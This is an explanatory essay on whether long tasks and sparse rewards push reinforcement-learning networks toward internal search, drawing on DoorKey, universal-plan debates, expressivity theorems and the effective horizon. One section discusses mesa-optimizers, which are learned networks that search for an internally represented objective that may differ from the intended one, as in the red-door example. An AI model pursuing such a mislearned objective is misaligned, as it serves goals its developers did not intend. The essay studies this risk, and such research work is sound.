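# Long planning horizons and sparse rewards as drivers of internal search

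## What is being claimed about long tasks and internal search?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts and receives a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more reward the next time. Many arguments in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, depend on a prediction about what this training produces. The prediction is that if a task needs a long, coordinated series of actions and gives reward only at the end, a network that only reacts to its current situation will fail, and training will favour networks that plan internally before they act.

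Stated this briefly, the prediction conflates a long task, a task that is hard to learn, an agent that knows how its world works, and an agent that searches when it acts. Even in a very small example, it is fairly easy to have some of these without the others.

### A robot, a key and a door

RL researchers use a test task called DoorKey, which is part of a collection of small grid worlds called MiniGrid. A robot starts in one of two rooms separated by a locked door. The key is somewhere in the robot's room, and the reward is at a green square in the other room.

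The *state* is everything that matters for what happens next: where the robot stands, which way it faces, where the key is, and whether the door is open. An *action* is a single move. *Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions* (2022), a paper that uses the same grid worlds, lists seven: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens doors) and "done". A *policy* is the rule the robot uses to choose an action from what it observes. A *reactive* policy chooses actions without comparing predicted futures. For example, the robot might head for the key whenever its hands are empty and for the door whenever it holds the key.

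The robot's score for a whole attempt is the *return*, the sum of its rewards with later ones shrunk by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calculates that with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so taking longer reduces its value slightly. With γ = 0, only the reward from the robot's next step would count.

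The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), which people use as a rough horizon. This gives 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 20 for γ = 0.95. The share of the total weight beyond step *n* is γⁿ, so at γ = 0.99 about 37% of the weight lies past step 100. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) gives a stricter definition, the smallest number of steps after which the remaining share drops below a chosen tolerance. For γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 5%, that is 299 steps.

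The term "effective horizon" has more than one meaning in this literature. *A Model-Free Universal AI* uses it, and *POMRL* (2022), a paper on planning with learned models, uses "effective planning horizon" for 1/(1−γ). Both describe how steeply the designer discounts the future. The *effective horizon* H of Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan instead measures how much lookahead a task requires. The *nominal horizon* T is the number of steps from the start of a task to its end.

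A *value function* is a learned estimate of the total future reward from a state, or from a state and an action. If the robot has accurate estimates for each action in its current state, it only needs to take the action with the highest one. It predicts nothing as it walks, because the estimates already take the future into account. The discount matters for this to work. In Murphy's example of a tiny corridor with a reward at one end, every action in every position scores 1 without discounting (γ = 1), because the agent can always reach the goal later. The agent therefore can't use the values to choose a direction. At γ = 0.9, the shorter route scores higher.

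How does the robot come by such estimates? Suppose it picks up the key at step 12, drops it, wanders, picks it up again, opens the door and stumbles onto the green square at step 60. One reward arrives, and sixty actions preceded it. Working out which of them caused it is the problem of *credit assignment*. A common method, temporal-difference learning, nudges the estimate for each state towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the state that followed:

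$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Here α sets the size of each update. Over many attempts, value spreads backwards from the green square to the open door, and then to the key.

A reward is *sparse* when it is zero on almost every step or every attempt. In DoorKey, as *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it, the robot gets nothing for picking up the key or opening the door. Success after *t* steps gives a reward of 1 − 0.9·*t*/*t*max, where *t*max is the number of steps allowed, so a robot that succeeds in half the allowed steps gets 0.55 and one that never reaches the goal gets 0. A *delayed* reward comes late but need not be rare. Task length is also separate from sparsity. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) describes a version of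 DoorKey that gives 0.2 for the key and 0.4 for unlocking the door, with small rewards for getting closer to each. The robot gets more feedback in this version but has just as far to walk.

*Model-free* methods learn a policy or a value function directly from experience. Murphy notes that they can need a great many interactions to find a good policy. *Model-based* methods first learn a *world model*, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action (for example, if an agent facing a door with the key in hand chooses "toggle", the door opens). They then compute a policy from the model or use it to look ahead. "Model-free" describes the training algorithm, so a network trained this way could still contain a world model and a procedure for consulting it, as the alignment argument predicts.

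### Where the searching happens

Search here means considering candidate actions or plans, predicting where they lead, and choosing among them based on those predictions. A system can search in several places, and much confusion comes from treating evidence about one place as evidence about another.

Search can happen during training and then stop, leaving a policy that may contain only the results of that search. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, learns by playing against itself. At each position, Monte Carlo tree search explores possible continuations and finds a better move than the network would choose alone, and training then teaches the network to imitate that choice. Murphy describes a related practice, in which an agent trains its policy on imaginary experience generated from a world model, as a way to "amortize the planning process into a reactive policy".

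AlphaZero also searches when it plays a match, using a program that programmers wrote separately from the network. The network picks out promising moves, so the program considers fewer options at each position, and estimates who is winning, so the program doesn't have to look as far ahead. The fact that the whole system searches therefore doesn't show whether the network itself does.

Language models can search in writing by producing a chain of thought (CoT) before they answer, in which they may list options and follow each one up. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) treat this text as a series of actions that earn no reward and don't change the outside world, but do change what the agent does next. They prove that an optimal policy never thinks in this setting. Each thought delays the reward by one step, which multiplies its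 value by the discount factor γ, so the agent would do better to immediately take the action that the thinking would have led to.

Thinking can still appear before the agent reaches that optimum. In Hanna and Corrado's toy corridor of ten positions, the agent starts with a bad habit of walking away from the goal and a good habit that it can switch to by taking a thought action. After one round of improvement, it thinks first and then walks to the goal. After four rounds it thinks only when it is far away, and after ten it does not think at all. Their model does not require the thought to predict or compare anything, so even written thinking is not necessarily search.

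Here, *internal search* means only search inside the network's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer while the network processes an input. It is one form of *decision-time search*, which is any search carried out while acting, whether by the network or by a program around it. Hanna and Corrado point to one reported case, a game-playing network from Guez and colleagues (2019). Bush and colleagues (2025) later found that this network proposes and evaluates future action sequences.

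The line between search and heuristics is still blurry. The post *clarifying mesa optimization* draws an analogy to a chess grandmaster who must move within one second. The grandmaster probably runs no elaborate tree search and relies on heuristics shaped by years of slower searching. On this view, neural networks are more likely to contain a messy stack of heuristics with some search-like parts than a clean tree search. If so, whether a network searches will often be a matter of degree.

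### The premises

Laid out in steps, the argument is this:

1. A long task has too many possible action sequences for a policy to store the right ones.
2. A reward that comes only at the end gives no step-by-step guide to which actions are good.
3. So policies that plan, by predicting where actions lead, score better than policies that react.
4. Training selects for policies that score better, so training on such tasks produces networks that search internally.

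The arithmetic behind the first premise is sound. With seven actions, the robot has 7ᵀ possible sequences of length T, which is about 282 million for ten steps and 8 × 10¹⁶ for twenty. Memorizing one good sequence would not help either. According to *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021), the wall, door, key, goal and robot's starting place all move at random between attempts in the 8×8 version of DoorKey. None of this settles whether a policy has to store sequences at all.

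The step from the second premise to the third is also doubtful. The second is about how hard it is to find a good policy with so little feedback, and the third is about what a good policy does once training has found it. A task can be very hard to learn but trivial to perform, such as opening a safe by entering its combination. The related claim that reaching distant outcomes takes consequentialist reasoning (choosing actions because of their predicted effects on a goal) also relies on the third premise. Each premise can be false even if the others are true, and the following sections test them in turn.

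Alignment researchers care about internal search because a network that searches must rank the outcomes it predicts by some standard. Training shapes that standard only indirectly, so the network may search competently for the wrong thing. For example, an agent that learned to reach doors in mazes where every door was red might head for red objects instead once the doors are blue.

### An early statement, and what it rests on

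The red-door example comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), who gave an early and careful form of the argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Good results alone don't make a system an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but its designer did all the optimizing. When training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, they call it a *mesa-optimizer*.

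Training does not favor internal search on every task. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a network that has learned them gains nothing from search. "Risks from Learned Optimization" argues, under the heading "Better generalization through search", that Go, chess and shogi are different. The best programs of the time used explicit tree search, and the paper argues that a model-free network that played chess well would plausibly have to learn something like it, given reasonable limits on computation.

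Their reason is a trade-off about where the optimizing gets done. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of policies still in the running. Training has P bits to spend on an environment with N different instances, each of which needs its own policy. Building a network that can do *x* bits of searching for itself costs *f*(*x*), and training must spread whatever remains over all N instances. The best amount of internal search is then

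$$x^* = \operatorname{arg\,max}_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

In an invented example, P is 1,000 bits, and a network that contributes 20 bits of search to each instance uses up 200 of them. With 5 instances, tuning alone gives each instance 200 bits, while the searching network gives 160 + 20 = 180. At 10 instances the two tie. With 50, tuning alone gives 20 bits and the searching network gives 16 + 20 = 36. Search does better when there are many instances because the network can apply its full search to each one, while the bits from tuning are divided among them.

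The formula depends on N, the variety of situations, but doesn't include the length of the task or the timing of the reward. Length might matter indirectly if longer tasks lead to more kinds of situation, but in this model a long task that is much the same every time creates no pressure towards search. Hubinger and colleagues have a second argument, from compression, that relates more closely to length. Writing out every turn of a long and complicated maze takes a long description, whereas a general maze-solving procedure is short, so a training process biased towards simple solutions might find the solver even if the system is trained on only one maze.

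They also list pressures against internal search. A penalty on running time favours heuristics worked out in advance. Training improves a network by small local changes, so it can reach a search algorithm only if partly built versions already help. That is far from obvious, since half a search procedure may be useless. They expected highly tuned heuristics to be the better choice for many systems of 2019, where training used vastly more computation than running the trained system. They call the formula a toy model with many questionable assumptions.

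When the paper appeared online as a series of posts, a reader disputed the link between search and generalization. Search carries over to new situations only if the searcher can accurately judge its options, their consequences, and the value of those consequences. AlphaZero has the first two because programmers gave it the rules of the game, but a network that has to learn how its world works may get them wrong. If the robot's world model treats locked doors as open, the robot can search longer and still choose a route through a locked door.

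The objection is strongest for long tasks. *POMRL* discusses agents that plan with a model estimated from limited data. The best planning horizon for such an agent can be shorter than the horizon over which its performance is evaluated, and it gets longer as the agent gets more data. So a long task strengthens the case for search only as far ahead as the agent's model stays accurate. If the agent has little data about the task, it may do better to look only a few steps ahead.

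## Can a reactive policy handle sequences of actions it has never seen?

The first premise of the argument is that in a new layout, the DoorKey robot almost certainly needs a sequence of actions it has never produced. With A actions and T steps there are Aᵀ possible sequences, and even a trillion attempts of thirty steps each would cover at most one in 22 trillion of the robot's possible sequences. The conclusion is that the robot can't be repeating a stored response, so it must be working the sequence out in advance.

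A reactive policy can handle sequences of actions it has never seen because it stores responses to states, and a sequence results from applying the policy at each step. In a DoorKey world with about 30 squares, for example, the robot can stand on any square and face four ways, the key can be in about 30 places, and the door is locked or open. That makes about 30 × 4 × 30 × 2 = 7,200 states, whether an attempt lasts ten steps or ten thousand. The robot's simple rule of getting the key and then opening the door also works in layouts it has never seen.

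But the number of states can also grow exponentially. If a state consists of n yes-or-no facts, there are 2ⁿ possible states, so a hundred facts give about 10³⁰. No table could hold a response to each, so a reactive policy would need a compact rule that covers them. Planning researchers debated whether such a rule was possible in the late 1980s.

### The dispute over universal plans

Classical planning programs took a starting situation and a goal and produced a list of actions. Such a list can fail when something unexpected happens, such as a baby knocking over the robot's blocks. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed giving the planner only a goal and having it work out a reaction to every situation it could anticipate. All the searching would happen before the robot acted, and the robot would then choose each action by looking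 up its current situation in this "universal plan".

In 1989 Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, objected that universal plans would be far too big. Suppose a robot has *n* sensors that each read 0 or 1, every combination of readings can occur, and *a* actuators can each be on or off. The number of different universal plans is then

$$(2^a)^{2^n}$$

while the number of different circuits with *g* logic gates is at most

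$$16^g\,(g+n)^{2g+a}.$$

If there are fewer circuits than plans, some plans have no circuit. Setting the number of circuits equal to the number of plans and solving for *g* gives a number of gates that grows exponentially with the number of sensors. For a single yes-or-no decision, this is about 20 million gates for 30 sensors and about 15 billion for 40. Accepting roughly correct actions doesn't help, because even deciding whether to act at all can require this many gates.

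Ginsberg's test case was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", which involves more than 9! = 362,880 arrangements. He expected chess to be worse, because moving one piece by one square can change the best move completely. But he accepted that a robot could prepare for the reasonably likely situations and replan in the others.

The proof's weakness is that it concerns the average function. Most functions from sensor readings to actions have no pattern, so there is no shorter way to write them down than a table. Ginsberg also admits that a computer running a planning program is itself a collection of gates, so the same count seems to make planning impossible, which is more than he wanted to prove. He answers that people evidently do figure out what to do, and that this relies on the world being predictable. But a predictable world could shorten a reactive rule just as well. And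 in a neural network, any internal search is part of the same fixed set of weights, so counting circuits gives no reason to expect a network that searches rather than one that reacts.

Chapman (1989) replied to Ginsberg in the same issue of *AI Magazine* with *Penguins Can Make Cake*. He pointed out that, by Ginsberg's reasoning, vision would take a computation exponential in the number of pixels. To illustrate the point, he spent a day writing Blockhead, a program that copies any stack of lettered blocks. A circuit of 152 gates makes its decisions, and it gets information about the scene only through a few movable markers. It puts one marker on the bottom block of the stack it has to copy and finds another block with the same letter. It moves any blocks on top of that one to the table, one by one. Then it puts the block in place, moves the first marker up and repeats until the marker reaches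 empty space.

45 blocks can be arranged in 45! ≈ 10⁵⁶ ways, and Blockhead acts correctly in all of them because almost none of the differences between them matter. To dig out a block, Blockhead only has to detect that something is on top of it, whatever that is.

Ginsberg had complained that an earlier solution hid the difficulty in the sensors, because it assumed a sensor for how much of "fruitcake" was finished. Blockhead's markers are much less specialized than that sensor, although its visual system reads the block positions directly from the simulator. Blockhead also stores where its markers are, so its actions don't depend only on its current sensor readings, and Chapman rejects the label "reactive" for the larger system it is based on. But Blockhead never predicts or compares futures, so it counts as reactive by the definition used here.

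Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, defended his plans as a way to trade memory for speed. Schoppers (1994), in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, found that universal plans for a world of N blocks grow only in proportion to N³, although the world has roughly Nᴺ states. For ten blocks, this means a plan size of a thousand, up to a constant factor, compared with ten billion states. The plans are smaller because their rules use variables. A rule can refer to "the block on top of x", so it doesn't need a separate version for every block.

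Not every problem has this kind of structure. In *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000) proved that no universal plan can be small, fast and complete in general, even in a weak sense of "complete", unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. "Small" and "fast" here mean that the plan's size and running time grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The polynomial hierarchy is a series of complexity classes, each containing the one before, and it collapses if the classes stop growing at some level. Theorists strongly believe that this doesn't happen (*On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms*, 2011). Removing either limit makes the problem easy, because an enormous table can answer quickly and a small program can run a planner for as long as necessary. But a network of modest size that does a fixed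 amount of computation per action is subject to both limits, whether it searches or not.

### A long task with a short rule, and a puzzle without one

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten discs. There are six ways to choose which peg to take from and which to move to, so Aᵀ is 6¹⁰²³, or about 10⁷⁹⁶.

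A short rule finds the best next move from any legal position:

1. Start with the largest disc, and let the target be the goal peg.
2. If the disc is on the target peg, leave the target as it is. If it isn't, note "move this disc to the target" and make the third peg (neither the disc's own peg nor the target) the new target.
3. Go to the next smaller disc and repeat step 2. After the smallest disc, carry out the last move noted.

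Suppose two discs are on the left peg and the goal is the right peg. The rule records "large disc to the right", changes the target to the middle peg, and records "small disc to the middle". It then makes the move it recorded last. On the next turn the small disc is already on its target, so the last recorded move is the one for the large disc. With ten discs, the rule makes ten checks per move and never tries out an alternative. An eleventh disc doubles the length of the task but adds only one check per move.

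In Sokoban, a warehouse keeper pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so a box in a corner is stuck for good. Whether a push is safe can also depend on where every other box still has to go. Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Bylander (1994) had already proved the same for deciding whether any plan reaches the goal in general planning problems written in the standard language STRIPS. Some Sokoban levels encode difficult logic problems, so a compact, fast rule that always found the shortest solution would solve those too, and few theorists expect such a rule to exist. *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues, 2023) concludes that a fixed-size network of the usual kinds probably can't solve Sokoban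 in general.

This result applies to the worst-case levels as levels get larger. It leaves open how well learned rules work on the levels people play, or on boards of one fixed size. It also limits internal search as much as reactive rules, because a network of fixed depth can't run a search that keeps getting longer.

### Which planning problems have general policies?

Many planning problems fall between these two. Researchers have trained networks on small instances of a puzzle and tested them on larger ones, hoping to get a policy that solves any instance without search. *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) calls this a general policy. The alternative is a general heuristic, which estimates the distance to the goal and guides a search. The paper trains its networks with search and uses the solution of one instance to improve the estimates for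 larger ones.

Graph neural networks, which pass information between related objects, can compute only what a logic with two variables and counting can express. In *Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2021) could use this limit to predict which puzzles the networks would solve. The networks learned optimal general policies where that logic was enough and failed where the puzzle needed three variables. These failures had more to do with what the networks could express than with a lack of search. In *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2022) solved such puzzles by adding derived facts to the description of the state, such as which objects a chain of relations connects.

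The later paper also stopped requiring the policies to be optimal, because many puzzles have no general optimal policy. In block stacking, for example, putting every block on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up always works and takes at most two moves per block. But finding the shortest solution is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for many other problems that have no known fast method. So whether block stacking requires search might depend on how heavily the reward penalizes extra moves.

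Mao and colleagues explain what makes a puzzle easy for a network by working backwards from the goal. For example, to clear block B when A is on top of it, the robot must clear A, free its hand and then lift A. The *width* of a problem is roughly the number of conditions the robot has to keep true while it works on the next one. If the width is k and the puzzle has N basic facts, a backward search takes on the order of N^(k+1) steps. Of the six standard puzzles they examined, each with a single fact as the goal, Blocks World has width 1, four transport and delivery puzzles have width 0, and only Sokoban has no constant width. They suspect that resource limits, such as scarce free space, rule out a small policy.

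A network can carry out this backward search in its own layers, but the number of layers it needs is proportional to T, the length of the best plan. Often, though, a simple test on the state shows which subgoal to pursue next. The network then needs no search, and its depth only has to match the depth of the tree of subgoals, which is roughly the logarithm of T. The rule for the Tower of Hanoi is an example, using ten checks for a solution of 1,023 moves.

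Mao and colleagues trained networks on puzzles with up to ten objects and tested them on up to 50. In one task, the network had to pick three matching objects in order, which takes two steps of backward reasoning. A one-layer network succeeded 20% of the time with ten objects and never with 50, while a two-layer network always succeeded. In a delivery task on a road map, a three-layer network's success rate fell from 100% to 23% at 50 cities, while a network that gained layers as the map grew stayed at 100%. In Blocks World, both kinds of network always cleared the block, but with 50 blocks the shallow one took 15.7 moves on average and the growing one took 3.5. So a network that is too shallow for a task may still complete it, but with more moves than necessary.

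### Worlds that are simpler than their best policies

The case for search is strongest when the rules of the world are simple but the right responses are complex, because a network could then store the rules and compute the responses as needed. Several theorems establish that such worlds exist.

Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built one whose state is a single number *s* between 0 and 1. Let L be the discount horizon 1/(1−γ). The two actions change the state as follows:

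$$f(s,0)=2s \bmod 1, \qquad f(s,1)=2s+2^{-L} \bmod 1$$

Doubling a number shifts its binary digits one place to the left. The reward is roughly the first digit, so it is higher when that digit is 1. Action 1 carries a small penalty and flips a later digit, which becomes the reward about L steps later. The best policy is to take action 1 whenever digit L+1 is 0. As a function of *s*, this policy switches actions so often that it has 2^(L+1) pieces, although the dynamics for each action have at most three. With γ = 0.9 there are 2,048 pieces, and with γ = 0.99 about 2.5 × 10³⁰.

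They prove that any piecewise linear policy that earns at least 92% of the best possible reward needs a number of pieces exponential in L, so a network with a fixed number of layers would have to be exponentially wide. An agent that uses the world's rules to plan k steps ahead and then consults a value function with 2^(L−k+1) pieces acts optimally. Each step of lookahead therefore halves the number of pieces to store, but trying every plan takes about 2ᵏ times as long.

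This is the formal result that most directly links horizon to search, but the policy is complicated only for a shallow network that receives *s* as one number. If the network received the binary digits separately, it would only have to read one of them. A network with about L layers could also extract the digit by repeated doubling, and it would still be reactive because it would not compare any options.

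Among worlds generated fully at random, with a horizon of ten steps and rules of at most four pieces, 8.6% had best policies with more than 100 pieces. Dong and colleagues trained a network with the model-free method DQN on a world whose best policy had 765 pieces. Even with 16,384 hidden units, the network fell short of the best reward, while planning just three steps ahead came close. They attribute this to limited expressive power, although a network that wide can represent far more than 765 pieces. DQN was training it to fit the value function, which has about 40,000 pieces. They also tested simulated robots on harder tasks, including turning a cube in a hand, and found no task whose best value function was too complex for a sufficiently large network.

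*On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) measures complexity by the size of logic circuits with a fixed number of layers. In its warm-up example, the state is a string of n bits, each action flips two of them, and the agent gets a reward when all the bits are 0. The agent can reach that state only if it starts with an even number of ones. Small circuits with a fixed number of layers can't compute whether the number of ones is even, so they can't compute the optimal value function, though they can compute how each action changes the state and the reward.

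The main theorem covers a larger family of worlds, in which a pointer moves along n bits and the agent may flip the bit under the pointer. The goal is a particular string, and an attempt lasts 2n+1 steps. Small shallow circuits can again compute the rules easily, but not the optimal value at the start. This holds for every goal string and for nearly all randomly chosen conditions on when flips work.

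But the theorems are about values, and the policies can be trivial. In the first example, the agent should flip any two ones. In the second, when flips always work, it should flip the current bit if it is wrong and otherwise move on. The agent can follow either policy without knowing how much reward it will collect.

Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this gap is too small to matter for neural networks, since networks with a fixed number of layers can represent both the rules and the values. They built a world where the best policy is hard to compute. The agent sees a logical formula with n variables and n clauses of three terms each. It can give up at once for a reward of 0.5, or set the variables one at a time and get 1 if the formula comes out true. The best first action depends on whether any setting makes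 the formula true, which is the NP-complete problem 3-SAT. Small shallow circuits can compute the rules, but under standard conjectures no polynomial-size network with a fixed number of layers can compute the best policy. In a companion world, the agent evaluates the gates of a circuit one by one, and the best policy is easy to compute while only the value is hard.

| World | Steps | Best policy | Best value function |
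|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling a number (Dong and colleagues) | Discount horizon L | 2^(L+1) pieces | Fractal |
| Flipping pairs of bits (Zhu and colleagues) | n | Easy | Hard for small shallow circuits |
| Flipping bits under a pointer (Zhu and colleagues) | 2n+1 | Easy if flips always work | Hard for small shallow circuits |
| Satisfying a formula (Feng and Zhong) | n+2 | NP-complete | NP-complete |
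| Evaluating a circuit (Feng and Zhong) | n+1 | Easy | P-complete |

With 100 variables, the formula world lasts 102 steps, about a tenth as many as the ten-disc Tower of Hanoi, but its best policy is far harder because of how the variables constrain each other. A world's rules may not be simple either. Dong and colleagues note that a world can contain endlessly complicated details that never affect the reward, in which case the value function is simpler than the model.

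### Would training choose the search?

Even where search would be more compact, gradient descent still has to find it. In the online discussion of the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, one reader thought that a large enough set of heuristics could reach any level of performance on realistic tasks, and that a network that did search might stop doing so if it were made larger. A co-author replied that heuristics do fairly well in a varied environment but that adding search does better, and suspected that AlphaZero's network would need more internal search to play as well without its tree search as it does with it.

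Another participant offered a game in which heuristics seem hopeless. On each turn the player adds an A or a B to a string of text, and a scrambling function called SHA-256 turns the result into a new string. After ten turns, the player wins if the first bit is 1. The player can't tell from a string whether it is promising, and can only choose by computing what happens. The first reader agreed and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but could not define them. In this game, though, little computation is needed. If the scrambled bits behave like coin flips, a solo player can win 99.6% of the time by moving at random for seven turns and then checking the eight possible endings.

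Participants disagreed about the definition of search. Some meant listing actions and evaluating their consequences. Others meant any general method that takes in a problem and returns a solution. They pointed out that people working on hard problems spend most of their time on subproblems and analogies and evaluate few complete options. The rule for the Tower of Hanoi is not search in either sense, since it considers no alternatives and solves only one kind of problem.

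The argument from novelty goes through for a task if all of the following hold:

- The network keeps meeting states that differ from its training in ways that matter, beyond new orderings of familiar ones.
- No reactive rule that fits in the network chooses well enough to earn the reward that search would earn.
- The network can learn an accurate world model, and the model and the search procedure together take up less room than the rule would.
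- The search fits into the computation that the network can do before each action.
- Gradient descent can reach the search procedure through small changes that each improve the score.

DoorKey and the Tower of Hanoi fail the second condition at any length. The scrambling game fails the third in practice, because the network would have to learn SHA-256 from examples. Large Sokoban levels fail the fourth. The fifth is the hardest to judge in advance. Dong and colleagues tried building repeated lookahead into a network's structure and found the network hard to train even in one of their toy worlds. Small Sokoban levels might meet all five conditions, so networks that have learned to play them are a natural place to look for internal search.

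## How long is a task from the learner's point of view?

Learners that begin by acting at random solve many tasks that the argument's second premise suggests should be far out of reach. The premise is that a reward at the end gives no step-by-step guide. Taken at face value, this means that the amount of training needed to find a good policy grows exponentially with the number of steps. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, investigated why these learners succeed.

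### The worst case

Suppose a safe has a six-digit combination. It gives no sign of anything until the sixth digit, and then opens only if all six are right. Each failed attempt rules out one combination in a million, so a learner needs about 500,000 attempts, or 3 million key presses, for an even chance of opening it. In general, a task with A actions and T steps can take about

$$T \cdot \frac{A^T}{2}$$

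steps to learn. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that trying sequences in random order is enough to reach this figure in any deterministic world, meaning one where the same action in the same state always has the same result. They also prove that for every learning algorithm there is some world where it does hardly any better.

The worst case is a poor guide to practice, though. In the Atari game Freeway, the player has three actions for getting a chicken across a busy road. For the first 50 steps of the game, the formula gives about 10²⁵ training steps. PPO and DQN, two widely used deep RL algorithms, both find the best possible play in under 1.5 million training steps.

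### Trying a few steps, then playing at random

To explain the difference, Laidlaw and colleagues designed a very simple learning algorithm called GORP, for "Greedy Over Random Policy". It builds up a list of actions one at a time. To choose the next action, it does the following:

1. Replay the actions chosen so far, then try some sequence of k further actions.
2. Act at random until the attempt ends, and add up the reward from the current step onwards.
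3. Do this m times for each of the Aᵏ possible sequences, and average the results for each sequence.
4. Keep the first action of the sequence with the highest average and move on to the next step.

There are T actions to choose. Each choice takes Aᵏ × m attempts, and each attempt lasts T steps, so the total cost is T²Aᵏm steps. Since m can also be written as a power of A, this equals

$$T^2 A^{\,k+\log_A m}.$$

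Let m_k be the smallest number of random playouts with which GORP has at least an even chance of finding the best policy when it tries k actions at a time. The effective horizon is then

$$H = \min_k \,(k + \log_A m_k),$$

and learning with the best choice of k and m takes T²Aᴴ steps. H therefore takes the place of T in the exponent. If H is much smaller than T, the task is much easier to learn than its length suggests.

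The effective horizon, H, combines the length of the action sequences tried with the number of playouts given to each. With three actions available, trying every sequence of three actions once gives H = 3 + 0 = 3, and trying single actions with nine playouts each gives H = 1 + 2 = 3. So a learner facing an effective horizon of 3 may only have needed to average out luck across playouts, rather than work through every three-step plan.

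How much averaging it needs depends on how clearly the best action stands out. For tasks where no reward is negative and looking k steps ahead is enough, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$H_k \le k + \max \log_A\!\left(\frac{Q\,V^*}{\Delta^2}\right) + \log_A\!\big(6\ln(2TA^k)\big).$$

Here H_k is the value of k + log_A m_k for a given k. Q is the average reward that follows an action if the agent looks k steps ahead and then plays at random, V* is the most reward it could collect from that point, and Δ is the gap in Q between the best action and the next best. The maximum is over all states that the best policies visit. If the gap halves, the learner needs about four times as many playouts.

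### A late reward is not always a rare one

The first of the paper's four examples has the same structure as the silent safe. If GORP enters the right first digit and then presses keys at random, the safe opens once in 100,000 tries. GORP needs roughly that many playouts per digit to distinguish the right digit from the wrong ones, so H is about 1 + 5 = 6, the same as T.

In the second example, the safe gives a reward of 1 for each correct digit until the first mistake. A correct first digit always leads to a total reward of at least 1 and a wrong one to 0, so one playout per digit is enough and H is 1. GORP learns the combination in 60 attempts, or 360 key presses, instead of millions.

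The third example delays all of these rewards to the end, so the safe gives nothing for six digits and then the whole amount at once. H is still 1, even though this safe might seem as hard as the first, because GORP uses only the total reward for each attempt, and the totals haven't changed.

In Freeway, the fourth example, the formula gives H ≤ 10.2 with k = 1 at the hardest point in the first 50 steps. This corresponds to trying each single action about 25,000 times, with random play afterwards, for a total of at most 184 million steps. That is over a hundred times what PPO and DQN needed, but the worst-case figure is too high by a factor of about 10¹⁹.

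The first safe was hard because almost every attempt scored the same. The second premise is right about that safe but wrong about the third. The third safe's reward comes just as late, but a bad attempt still scores differently from a slightly better one. Whether a reward is sparse also depends on the learner. A pass-or-fail reward is sparse for a learner that nearly always fails, but only delayed for one that passes half the time.

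Delay can still make learning harder. Suppose the safe gives a reward at the end for every right digit, including those after a mistake. Luck with the other digits then hides the effect of the first one, and the number of playouts has to grow roughly in proportion to T, which adds about log_A T to H. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment in language models, notes that the noise from giving a long series of decisions one final score follows no universal rule based on length alone. GORP ignores the timing of rewards by design, so the equal values of H for the second and third safes don't show that every algorithm would learn both equally fast.

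### Faint signals and misleading ones

DoorKey is an example of a task where the agent only has to reach a goal. If reaching it earns 1 whenever it happens, and everything else earns 0, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that k = 1 is always enough. An action has a positive value under random play exactly when the goal can still be reached after it, so the agent only needs to choose actions whose value is above zero. The effective horizon is then at most

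$$1+\log_A\frac{\ln(2T)}{p},$$

where p is the smallest chance that random play reaches the goal after any action that leaves it reachable. The difficulty lies entirely in how rarely random play succeeds. In an empty MiniGrid room of 5×5 squares with a limit of 100 steps, p is about 1 in 730, which gives H ≤ 8.5, and a more careful calculation gives H < 1.64. The theorem doesn't directly cover the usual DoorKey reward, which also depends on how quickly the robot finishes.

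He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards*, prove a closely related result for mathematics problems that a language model answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, graded right or wrong at the end. They show that choosing the token with the highest value under random play is optimal. But random text almost never ends in a correct answer, so p is tiny, and their training method relies on a strong pre-trained model to reach correct answers.

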